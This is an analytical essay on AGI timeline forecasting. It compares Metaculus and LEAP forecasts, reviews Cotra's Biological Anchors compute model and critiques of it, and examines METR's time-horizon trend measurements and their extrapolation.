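| Mid-2026 | June 2028 | |
| Autumn 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |
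| After 10 November 2026 | | April 2030 |

Assigning the readings for August 2020, October 2021 and April 2022 to the weaker question is an inference. *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (Leong, 2022) refers only to "the first AGI", wording that once appeared in the weaker question. But a fall of six years to 2036 implies a starting point of 2042, which matches The Decoder's figure for the weaker question. A commenter also described the four tasks as almost solved, which would not have fit the stronger question's robotic assembly task.

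### The jumps and what happened beside them

Leong thought that recent research papers had caused the drop of April 2022, and one commenter attributed it to PaLM, a large language model from Google. Another pointed out that the number of forecasters had risen from 284 to 354 in a month. That many newcomers could have moved the date without anyone else changing their mind. If the site took a plain median and all 70 newcomers chose early dates, the new median would be a date that only 38% of the original forecasters had matched or preceded. If the original answers were spread over several decades, that date could easily be six years earlier than the old median. A third commenter could not tell whether the newcomers had thought carefully about the papers or were "following the crowd".

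By the end of October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, the Metaculus forecast for the weaker question had reached 2028. The forecast moved roughly 17 years earlier between early 2022 and 2023, and 14 of those years of change came before ChatGPT's release. The date from AI Impacts' surveys had hardly moved by 2022 and became earlier only in the following round. Metaculus forecasters reacted sooner, but that does not show that they reacted by the right amount.

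It is harder to explain why both dates moved later during 2021. A participant in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, a discussion from 2023, recalled 2021 as a year of strong research results and could think of no event in December 2021, when the trend seemed to turn. Another replied that the data were too noisy to date the turn to a particular month. Extrapolating a trend in forecasts can also mislead. One participant fitted a straight line to the AGI dates, which had been getting earlier by 5.5 years per year, and found that the forecast date would match the current date on 9 October 2025. Using only the data since 2022 changed the result to 31 October 2023, but on 9 October 2025 the median forecast was still about eight years away.

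Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, reports that the forecast AGI date moved from July 2031 to November 2033 during 2025. His explanation begins with the reasoning models that OpenAI released in late 2024, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Forecasters had hoped that training on mathematics and code would make models better at messier work, such as organising an event, but this mostly did not happen. Analysts also concluded that much of the improvement came from letting models think longer, which would soon become too expensive. Wiblin says he is not very confident in this explanation.

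The size of the change depends on the starting week. Wiblin starts from a forecast of July 2031, but a page saved in early 2025 shows April 2030. The shift to November 2033 is two and a third years from the first date and more than three and a half from the second. Two readings from October 2025, about two weeks apart, differ by four months, so changes of a few months on this question mean little.

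The reversal in 2026 was larger. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin dates the change of mood to December 2025, when many programmers found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could complete whole projects unsupervised. Later evidence included fast-growing revenue at AI companies. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, also found that the cost of having AI do a task had stayed at around 3% of the cost of having a human do it. That undercut one of the main arguments for the later dates forecast in 2025, and Wiblin partly withdrew that argument. Forecasters on Metaculus reacted more slowly than the programmers. Their AGI date was still November 2033 in January 2026, then moved to September 2032 by mid-March and November 2030 by the autumn.

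For each date, the table gives the years by which the community put the chance of AGI at 25%, 50% and 75%. These quartiles show which forecasts changed.

| When recorded | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | October 2026 | April 2030 | April 2038 |
| Late October 2025 | October 2028 | June 2033 | June 2045 |
| Autumn 2026 | March 2028 | November 2030 | October 2036 |

Between the last two rows, the 25% date moved about seven months earlier and the 75% date moved almost nine years earlier. The community had largely stopped expecting AGI to arrive in the 2040s, but it did not think AGI was much more likely in the next year or two.

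The forecast for the weaker question moves differently now that its date is close. In 2023 the median forecast was January 2026. That month passed without the question resolving, and the forecast has since moved later about as fast as time passes. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) relays a post by Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, saying that different models had met three of the four conditions by February 2026, with only the video game left. The recent movement may therefore have little to do with progress in AI, and the date may now depend mostly on when somebody takes the trouble to have one system pass all four tests.

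The site's answers are also inconsistent with each other. In autumn 2026, the median answer to a third question, on how long superintelligence will take after weakly general AI, was 28 months. Counting from September 2027, that puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median date for ordinary general AI. Medians can't strictly be added this way, and only 357 people had answered the third question, compared with 1,900 for the AGI question. But participants in the 2023 discussion had already noticed the same inconsistency.

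### Incentives and copying

According to The Decoder, Metaculus scores its forecasters, which gives them a reason to keep their forecasts current. This works well for questions that resolve soon, such as one about next month's inflation. But the AGI question is scheduled to close in December 2199, so a user who leaves a careless forecast on it may not get a bad score for decades. LEAP's organisers also intend to track whose forecasts prove accurate, which is feasible for the many questions that resolve by 2030 but hardly feasible for the AGI date.

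The 2022 tournament's use of reciprocal scoring was an attempt to get around this. Reciprocal scoring immediately rewards forecasters for correctly predicting what another group of skilled forecasters will say. This encourages accuracy if the other group's answer is close to the truth, but otherwise it encourages forecasters to guess the conventional view.

Prediction markets reward accuracy, but few have a clear question about AGI. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the Metaculus criteria and shows an expected date of about 2036. Very few traders have taken part, and they bet play money. The expected date is a mean, so it will tend to be later than the median that Metaculus publishes. According to Longterm Wiki, Kalshi has a real-money market on whether AI will pass a Turing test before 2030, but that is only one part of the AGI question. Real money would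 not fully solve the problem of forecasting distant dates, because a trader who is sure about 2050 could earn interest elsewhere until then.

Copying is easiest on Metaculus, where the forecasting form displays the community's quartiles next to the user's own and the AGI question's page lists the AI Futures Project's November 2026 update among the "key factors". Respondents to AI Impacts' surveys answer without seeing one another's dates. LEAP publishes its results after each wave, so panelists can read their colleagues' previous answers, and its AGI question requires them to think about their colleagues' opinions.

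When forecasters copy each other, their average is less reliable than the size of the crowd suggests. If n forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ, their average is only as reliable as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent forecasters. Preventing copying would not bring ρ down to zero, because forecasters also read the same news. Even if ρ is only 0.1, the average of the 1,900 people on Metaculus is about as reliable as that of ten independent forecasters, and so is the average of 300 panelists. The larger crowd is therefore hardly a reason to prefer the Metaculus date.

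### Why the dates are twenty years apart

In November 2026 the Metaculus forecast was April 2030, while LEAP's most recent date was 2050. A couple of the twenty years between them are due to timing. The last Metaculus reading before LEAP's eighth wave was September 2032, and the panel has not had a chance to respond to what happened afterwards. The condition attached to LEAP's date narrows the gap. Without it, the experts' 50% point would fall around 2057. Metaculus forecasters, by contrast, can put probability on any date, including after 2199, where they placed 1.7% in early 2025.

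The definitions probably account for much more. A system could meet the Metaculus conditions with a set of demonstrations and test scores. To meet LEAP's definition, it has to be on sale at a reasonable price and outperform strong professionals in every non-physical occupation, and most of the panel has to agree that it does. According to an analysis summarised by Longterm Wiki, a system could pass all four Metaculus tests and still be unable to work independently enough to replace human workers. But only Metaculus requires robotics, so an AI that could do all office work but could not assemble a model car would meet LEAP's definition first.

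The groups also consist of different people. LEAP's organisers recruit its forecasters, while Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, and someone who expects AGI in 2080 has little reason to keep returning to the question of when it will arrive. Forecasting skill does not seem to explain the disagreement, because people with excellent records have given very different answers. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that in October 2022 the tournament's superforecasters put the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030 at about 1%. Three months later Samotsvety (2023), a group of forecasters who also have a strong record, put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 31%. They were forecasting a system that could pass a demanding Turing test, so part of the difference comes from the question.

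Asking LEAP's panelists the Metaculus question would be an easy way to test how much of the twenty-year gap comes from the definitions and how much from the people. If their forecasts fell in the early 2030s, the two groups would disagree mainly about what to call AGI. If their forecasts stayed around 2050, the two groups would disagree about AI itself.

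## Forecasts from computing power: the Biological Anchors model

When a model's date looks wrong, critics can look for the input responsible, which they can't do with a date from a survey or a panel. Ajeya Cotra circulated the best-known model of AI timelines, Biological Anchors, as a draft in 2020 while working at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk. Its median date for transformative AI was about 2050. In an interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra defines transformative AI as AI that would make the economy grow about ten times faster, or roughly 30% a year instead of 3%.

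The model estimates when a developer could afford enough computation to train such a system. It measures computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The date depends on how many FLOP the training needs and how fast the number a developer can afford grows. Both numbers are enormous, so they are easiest to compare in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

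### How much computation the training needs

Nobody had trained a transformative system, so there was nothing to measure directly. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, started from the human brain, which she estimated to perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. She assumed that a transformative model built with the methods of 2020 would need about ten times as much to run. For an ordinary neural network of that size, her formula for the computation needed in training is:

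training FLOP = F × H × K × Pᵅ

F is the number of FLOP the model performs per "subjective second", the time it needs to take in as much data as a person does in one second. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, which she put at about 3 × 10¹⁴. K × Pᵅ is the number of training examples. With α at about 0.8, a network with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as many examples. H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds of experience the model needs before it gets a useful signal of how well it did. A model that predicts the next word gets that signal almost at once, while one that learns to run a research project might wait months.

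H, the length of each training example, affects the estimate most. The report's median for the number of examples is about 22 trillion. Training takes 10¹⁶ × 30 × 2.2 × 10¹³, or about 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP, if each example lasts 30 seconds, and a million times more if each lasts a year. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty and considered every value from one second to several years plausible. She therefore split the neural network estimate into three hypotheses and added three others based on different biological quantities.

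| Anchor | What it assumes | Median FLOP, 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training resembles the computation in one brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A neural network that learns from seconds or minutes of experience at a time | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | A model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A neural network that learns from hours or days at a time | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
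| Long horizon | A neural network that learns from months or years at a time | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Training resembles the computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | Training needs more than the evolution anchor | | 10% |

The lifetime and evolution anchors add up the computation done by brains instead of using the formula. For the lifetime anchor, a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds, about 32 years, performs 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by roughly a thousand, partly because AI systems already needed far more data than people do. By her estimate, GPT-3 was trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of text. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that 10²¹ creatures were alive at any time, each with the brain of a nematode worm (10⁴ FLOP per second), and multiplied their combined rate by the 10¹⁶ seconds since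 neurons appeared.

She then lowered the probability that transformative AI would require relatively little computation. DeepMind had already used about 10²³ FLOP for its StarCraft-playing system AlphaStar, and if that were enough, somebody would already have built transformative AI. She therefore ruled out anything below that level and discounted anything up to 10²⁷ FLOP. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability, which is one reason for its low weight.

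The weights are judgements. Cotra gave an 80% chance that the computing power implied by the long-horizon anchor, or less, would be enough, but wrote that she could understand someone who said a third. David Roodman reviewed a draft in April 2020, and his main criticism, in *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, was aimed at its "ecumenical" mixing of the anchors. Mixing makes sense if the anchors are rival hypotheses and one is roughly right, but it offers less protection if they are all wrong in the same direction. Cotra reserved 10% for a requirement above all the anchors and nothing for one below them all, although the wide spread around each anchor partly makes up for this.

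### When a developer can afford it

The required training run becomes feasible as developers spend more, computation gets cheaper, and better algorithms need less of it. Cotra assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that this amount would then double about every 2.5 years. She capped spending at 1% of the largest economy's GDP, roughly the scale of the Manhattan and Apollo projects, and assumed that GDP would grow by 3% a year. She also assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years.

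In the model, algorithmic progress halves the computing requirement every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor, until the total reduction reaches a limit. For the medium-horizon anchor, the halving time is two years and the limit is 1,000-fold. The limit is 100-fold for the short-horizon anchor and 100,000-fold for the evolution anchor.

At 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, $1 billion buys 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. For each later year, the model calculates how much computation is affordable and adds up the probability that it is enough. The resulting probabilities were about 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Scott Alexander's summary, *Biological Anchors* in Astral Codex Ten, puts the median at 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) wrote that the model's results had been close to her overall view at the time, though her own probabilities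 "bounced around quite a lot".

### What an error costs in years

Suppose effective compute (training computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms) grows by g orders of magnitude a year. If the true compute requirement differs from the estimate by k orders of magnitude, the date moves by k/g years.

For the medium-horizon anchor after 2025, Cotra assumes that effective computing power grows by 0.39 orders of magnitude a year, or about 2.5 times. Spending contributes 0.12, cheaper hardware 0.12 and better algorithms 0.15. She expected faster growth before 2025, while spending climbed to $1 billion. Alexander's February 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, puts the growth she expected at 3.6 times a year (0.56 orders of magnitude) and the growth observed since at 10.7 times (1.03).

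| Error in the requirement | At 2.5× a year | At 3.6× a year | At 10.7× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 order of magnitude | 2.6 years | 1.8 years | 1 year |
| 3 orders | 8 years | 5 years | 3 years |
| 7 orders (short to long horizon) | 18 years | 13 years | 7 years |
| 13 orders (lifetime to evolution) | 33 years | 23 years | 13 years |

The faster effective compute grows, the less it matters which anchor is right. At the observed rate, a forecaster who accepts the short-horizon anchor and one who accepts the long-horizon anchor should give dates only seven years apart.

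The formula assumes steady growth, but growth in the model eventually slows. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* notes that in the model, algorithms stop improving after about 45 years and hardware prices stop falling after about 50. From then on, affordable computation grows only as fast as GDP. At 3% a year, each further tenfold increase takes 78 years. The evolution anchor on its own therefore reaches a 50% chance in about 2090 and is still near 50% in 2100.

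An error of one or two orders of magnitude changes the forecast date little, but the error could be larger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, makes this point in his dialogue *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). In it, a fictional Hans Moravec uses the same calculation as the table to argue that even two errors of one order each, in the same direction, would move his 2010 date for human-level AI by only about seven years. By Yudkowsky's account, the real Moravec predicted the growth of supercomputers almost perfectly. The machines he expected by 2010 arrived in 2008, but without human-level AI.

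Yudkowsky argues that the date depends on three things: the computation available, the state of knowledge about intelligence, and the amount of computation that AGI needs at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the available computation, but they know "almost nothing" about how much AGI needs. They can't infer that requirement from the brain either, because a designer who really understood intelligence could build a mind that uses far less computation than the brain.

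Cotra's model includes all three. It represents growing knowledge as algorithmic progress, and the medians in its distribution for the computation required span thirteen orders of magnitude, which is hardly a confident claim. She also improved on Moravec by counting the computation needed to train a system, while he had counted only the computation needed to run one. But Yudkowsky objects that no biological quantity is evidence about how much computation is required, and a wider distribution does not answer that objection.

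### The same model with other people's inputs

The inputs for spending, prices and algorithms are easier to check. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) compares Cotra's values with forecasts by superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament.

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2025 | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 |
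| Price of computation halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Spending on that run doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Algorithms halve the requirement every | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years |

The model gives a date of about 2090 when it uses the superforecasters' medians and Cotra's own distribution for the requirement. Spending growth accounts for more of the difference than any other input. Many superforecasters applied a modest multiplier to the current cost of a training run, whereas Cotra asked what a company would pay if it thought transformative AI was within reach. By July 2023, Epoch AI's estimates had shown that the $35 million forecast for 2024 was too low, although Cotra's $1 billion was still far above the cost of any known run.

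The superforecasters came closer than Cotra to later estimates of algorithmic progress, the input she had researched least. However, the tournament asked only about image classification up to 2030, so Hadshar had to extrapolate the answers to the rest of the century.

With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gives a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but when the organisers asked them directly, their median was 3.75%, for a definition that requires the world economy to grow by more than 15% in a year. They gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070. Their pessimism about spending and prices therefore explains only part of their scepticism. They probably also doubted that affordable computation would be enough, or that it would lead to such rapid growth.

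### The revision to 2040

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to about 2040. She gave it a 15% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 35% chance by 2036, whereas two years earlier she had put the chance by 2036 at 15%.

Part of the revision came from changes to the hardware assumptions. As Hadshar recounts, Cotra had used the V100 chip as her reference, but its successor, the A100, was two to three times as powerful. She had used rental prices, but large companies paid only a half to a third as much. She had also assumed that training runs would use a third of a chip's capacity, but they had reached about half. Together these corrections raised the computation per dollar in 2025 about tenfold. At the model's growth rate of 0.39 orders of magnitude a year, a tenfold increase takes about two and a half years, so the corrections account for about a quarter of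 the revision.

The rest of the shift came mainly from Cotra's view of what the training requires. An abstract of her update lists a lower bar for what counts as transformative, the possibility that training over short horizons is enough, and surprisingly fast progress in the field. The short-horizon anchor requires about 3.5 orders of magnitude less computation than the medium-horizon one, so switching entirely to it would move the date about nine years earlier. Giving it some of the medium-horizon anchor's weight and lowering the bar could easily account for the rest.

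Some evidence pointed to later dates. Cotra thought a $1 billion training run by 2025 had become less likely after technology stocks fell. A 2022 study of a language model called Chinchilla also found that training data should grow in proportion to the number of parameters, P, whereas her report had assumed growth in proportion to P⁰·⁸. For a model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, this change multiplies the data by about 800 if the constant K stays the same, enough to delay the date by seven years. The effect would be smaller if a new fit also lowered K.

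Cotra's update did not simply assume faster algorithmic progress. A reader asked in the comments whether she still assumed that efficiency doubled every 2.5 years, when newer data suggested it doubled every year.

### Why the date came out late

In his 2026 retrospective, Alexander argues that most of the model's structure held up. AI improved mainly through more computation, and effective compute remained a useful measure of progress. Cotra's estimates of spending and hardware prices were close. Yet Alexander considers a date in the 2050s no longer plausible, and notes that the model gave less than a 10% chance of AGI arriving as early as the current median forecast.

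Alexander mainly blames Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra relied mostly on a study by Hernandez and Brown, who measured how much computation it took to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019 it took 44 times less, a halving about every 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving time to 2 to 3.5 years because she expected slower progress on broad abilities than on a narrow, well-defined task. According to Alexander, later research found that progress on broad abilities was faster. Matching an old image classifier was an easy problem on which researchers had already made the simplest improvements, and frontier systems left much more room for improvement. He puts the actual gain from algorithms at 3 times a year, compared with the roughly 1.3 times Cotra expected.

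His numbers show how much of the error came from computation and how much from algorithms. Epoch AI's figure of 10.7 times a year multiplies 3.6 times from computation by 3 times from algorithms. Cotra expected a total of 3.6 times a year, with about 2.8 times from computation. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three quarters of the shortfall and computation for the rest, partly because developers trained their models for longer, which the report ignored. Cotra's adjustment to the 16-month halving time caused about a third of the error in algorithms, and the rest came from the evidence available in 2020.

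The figure of 3 times a year is uncertain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analysed more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every 8 months, a gain of 2.8 times a year, but the 90% interval for the halving time runs from 2 to 22 months. Cotra's halving times, 24 to 42 months, are all longer than that, though the shortest is only 2 months outside the interval.

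A simplified version of the model shows how much these corrections matter. It uses only the medium-horizon anchor, which Alexander says gives nearly the same result as the full mixture, and starts with the 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP that Cotra expected to be affordable in 2025.

| Yearly growth in computation | Yearly gain from algorithms | Ceiling on algorithms | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7× (Cotra) | 1.4× (Cotra) | 1,000-fold | 2045 |
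| 1.7× (Cotra) | 3× (observed) | 1,000-fold | 2045 |
| 1.7× (Cotra) | 3× (observed) | None | 2032 |
| 3.6× (observed) | 3× (observed) | None | 2030 |

The first date is earlier than 2052, partly because the full model slows down gradually as it approaches its ceilings. Alexander writes that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close to current views. The table supports him only if the correction also removes the ceiling on algorithmic progress. With the ceiling in place, algorithmic gains reach their thousandfold limit well before 2045 at either rate, so the date doesn't change. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year from 2020, it would reach the ceiling during 2026.

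The slow end of Ho and colleagues' interval, a halving time of 22 months, weakens his explanation further. With no ceiling and Cotra's growth in computation, it gives a date of 2042.

The last row agrees with a calculation that Alexander reports. In 2023 Tom Davidson extended Cotra's model to include AI that speeds up AI research, which moved its median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox put Epoch AI's growth figures into Davidson's version and got 2030. That date depends on computation continuing to grow at its recent pace until then. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would likely be possible by 2030, and growth of 3.6 times a year from Cotra's starting point gives almost exactly that amount. Growth beyond that would require a vast expansion of power supply and chip production.

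If spending and algorithms then reached Cotra's ceilings, effective compute would grow only through cheaper hardware and a larger economy, by about 0.13 orders of magnitude a year. Closing a gap of one order of magnitude between available and required compute would take seven or eight years, compared with one year at the current rate. A small error in the estimated requirement could therefore shift the model's date between the early 2030s and around 2040.

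Some critics had already identified the model's forecast for algorithms as a weak input. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the model mostly restated an assumption that hardware would keep getting cheaper, and added almost in passing that the algorithm forecast rested on a single paper. Hobbhahn's *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022) used a doubling time of 1.3 to 1.6 years for algorithmic efficiency. Even that rate, a gain of 1.5 to 1.7 times a year, is only about half of Alexander's figure. Hobbhahn also objected that Cotra entered key growth rates as single numbers rather than distributions. Distributions would have put more probability on early dates, and a formal test might have shown how strongly the result depended on algorithms.

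### Whether the anchors measure anything

Correcting the growth rates does not answer Yudkowsky's main objection, because nobody has yet observed how much computing power AGI requires. Alexander finds the anchors reasonable because they fit how far AI has come since 2020 and how far it still seems to have left to go, and because the corrected model agrees with current opinion. That agreement is weak support, since forecasters who expect AGI around 2030 could be wrong too, and some of them formed their views partly by adjusting Cotra's model.

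Alexander also argues that the extreme anchors hardly matter, since the highest and lowest cancel out and leave the plausible one in the middle. A critic who replied to him in 2026 objected that averaging removes random errors from estimates that are each connected to the true value, but can't fix a method whose estimates have no such connection. On this view, the calculation about nematodes should have reduced readers' trust in the middle anchors as well. Cotra did have reasons for the middle anchors that don't depend on nematodes, including the measured relationship between a network's size and the data it needs. But the critic is right that the middle anchors' closeness to the average of the others adds no evidence.

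Alexander and the critic also disagree about what has driven recent progress. Yudkowsky had expected new methods to make calculations based on computing power out of date. Alexander sees only one relevant change since 2020, letting models compute for longer before they answer, and thinks it is too small to count. The critic thinks it is exactly the kind of change Yudkowsky meant, because GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, while earlier generations used about a hundred times as much as their predecessors. If the critic is right, training computation alone has become a worse guide to what a model can do.

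Alexander's test of the horizon lengths is also inconclusive. He argues that the anchor based on seconds is wrong because AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds, and many that take hours, without being AGI. But the measurements he cites, METR's time horizons, concern the length of the tasks a model can complete, while Cotra's horizon is the amount of experience behind each training signal. Her short-horizon anchor allows for short-horizon skills to carry over to longer tasks, so a model that learns mostly by predicting the next word and can then do hours of work is, if anything, evidence for it. No one has yet used the 10³¹ FLOP that this anchor calls for with 2020 methods, although algorithmic gains may already have made up the difference.

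Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, made a more modest case for the model in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed that developers would almost certainly not build transformative AI by the brute-force training the model describes, and that computation was probably not the only obstacle. He used the model to judge which probabilities were reasonable. His own probabilities for transformative AI were at least 10% by 2036, 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100. He could sympathise with estimates from 10% to 50% for 2036, and from 25% to 75% for 2060.

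This defence is a better argument against very low probabilities for late dates than against high probabilities for early ones. If computation is plentiful by 2060 even on demanding assumptions, and researchers have had forty years to remove the other obstacles, it is hard to justify a very low probability of AGI by then. Arguing against a high probability for an early date requires the assumed growth rates to be right. It also requires a stronger premise, which Yudkowsky disputes, that AGI can't be built with much less computation than the anchors suggest. Karnofsky had little sympathy for anyone who gave more than a 50% chance by 2036. In autumn 2026 the Metaculus community, using its own definition of AGI, gave about a 75% chance by that year.

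## Forecasts from capability trends: time horizons and the AI Futures Model

Biological Anchors depends on how much computation AGI requires, a number nobody has observed. Trend models don't need that number because they start from what AI can already do. The forecaster measures some ability over several years, fits a line to the measurements and extends it to the level a milestone would require. Choosing that level still takes judgement, but the starting point and the slope come from data. Since 2025, forecasters have most often used the trend in METR's time horizon for software tasks.

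### How METR times tasks and fits a curve

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses tasks that a computer can score, mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, or an expert's estimate if there are no reliable times. An AI agent then attempts every task six times, and human reviewers check suspicious runs for tricks that earned the score without doing the work.

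AI agents fail more often on longer tasks, so METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the task's length in human time, h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is simply h. For any other success rate p, METR (2026) solves the same equation for the length:

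horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At an 80% success rate, the bracket equals ¼. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that in METR's original data the 80% horizon was about a quarter of the 50% horizon (two doublings shorter), which corresponds to a β of about 1. With that β, a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. It reaches 99% only on tasks that take a person a little over a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

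The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person would need for the task. The AI usually finishes several times faster. METR compares the AI with someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, who would need longer than an engineer who already knows the code. An AI's chance of success can also vary widely among tasks of the same length. GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

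### Doubling times from 2019 to 2026

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by Kwa and colleagues at METR, introduced the method with 11 leading models from 2019 to 2025. Their 50% horizons had doubled about every seven months. If a horizon starts at H₀ and doubles every D months, it reaches a target H after

months = D × log₂(H / H₀)

The best model at the time had a horizon of about an hour. Reaching a month of work, which the paper counts as 167 hours, takes log₂(167) ≈ 7.4 doublings. At seven months per doubling, that would take about 52 months, until mid-2029. The paper's 80% interval ran from mid-2028 to mid-2030, with early 2027 possible if the faster growth of 2024 and 2025 continued.

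METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and remeasured 14 of the models. The doubling time depends on both the suite and the starting year.

| Models from | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite | Yearly growth, new suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6× |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days | 7× |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days | 17× |

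The figures in the first row agree partly because METR reused the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. In the other rows, the trend steepened even though the models hadn't changed. The new tasks lowered the estimate for one version of GPT-4 from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 and raised GPT-5's from 138 minutes to 214. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. So a forecaster who switched to the new tasks in early 2026 would have moved to an earlier date without any new evidence about AI.

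METR published the latest measurements on 20 November in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to The Information's account, relayed in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, a 40-hour horizon would reach the 167-hour month in about seven and a half months, in mid-2027. That is much nearer to the original paper's early date than to its main interval.

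The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, treating the human times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less stable, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between people could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But if the same error affects every model, it shifts the whole trend line without changing its slope. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at four months per doubling the error would move a forecast by only about five months.

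An error that grows with task length would matter more because it would change the slope of the trend. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, which would cause such an error. Stronger professionals would finish faster, making the hardest tasks look shorter than they are and AI progress look slower than it is.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions whether equal multiples of human time are equally hard for AI. Using METR's 228 tasks and 26 models, he estimated how difficulty rises with task length instead of assuming a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's time horizon was near the bottom of this 2-to-30-minute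 range, and by early 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was above it, at about 60 minutes. Some of the rapid growth measured from 2023 or 2024 may therefore reflect how little difficulty rises in this range. That can't explain rapid growth since early 2025, because difficulty rises almost steadily at longer lengths.

### Exponential and superexponential growth

In exponential growth every doubling takes equally long. In superexponential growth each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first takes D months and each later one takes a fraction r of its predecessor's time, n doublings take

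months = D × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

As n increases, this total approaches D / (1 − r) and never exceeds it. If the first doubling takes four months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months.

The two assumptions lead to very different forecasts. The table starts from an 80% horizon of 3 hours, close to the 3 hours and 6 minutes that METR had measured by May 2026, and uses a working year of 2,000 hours.

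| Horizon needed | Exponential, 4-month doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 working year | 38 months | 25 months |
| 3 working years | 44 months | 27 months |
| 100 working years | 64 months | 33 months |
| No finite horizon is enough | Never | 40 months |

If time horizons grow exponentially, the forecast date depends heavily on the target horizon, and someone who thinks no finite horizon is enough gets no date. The target matters much less if growth is superexponential, because even very different targets are then reached within 15 months of each other.

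There are logical reasons to expect time horizons to grow superexponentially eventually. An AI that could match experts on projects of any length would have an infinite time horizon, which an exponential curve never reaches. A person who can run a year-long project also doesn't need twice as many skills to run a two-year one. But neither point establishes when the acceleration would start, and a forecast for the next few years depends on that.

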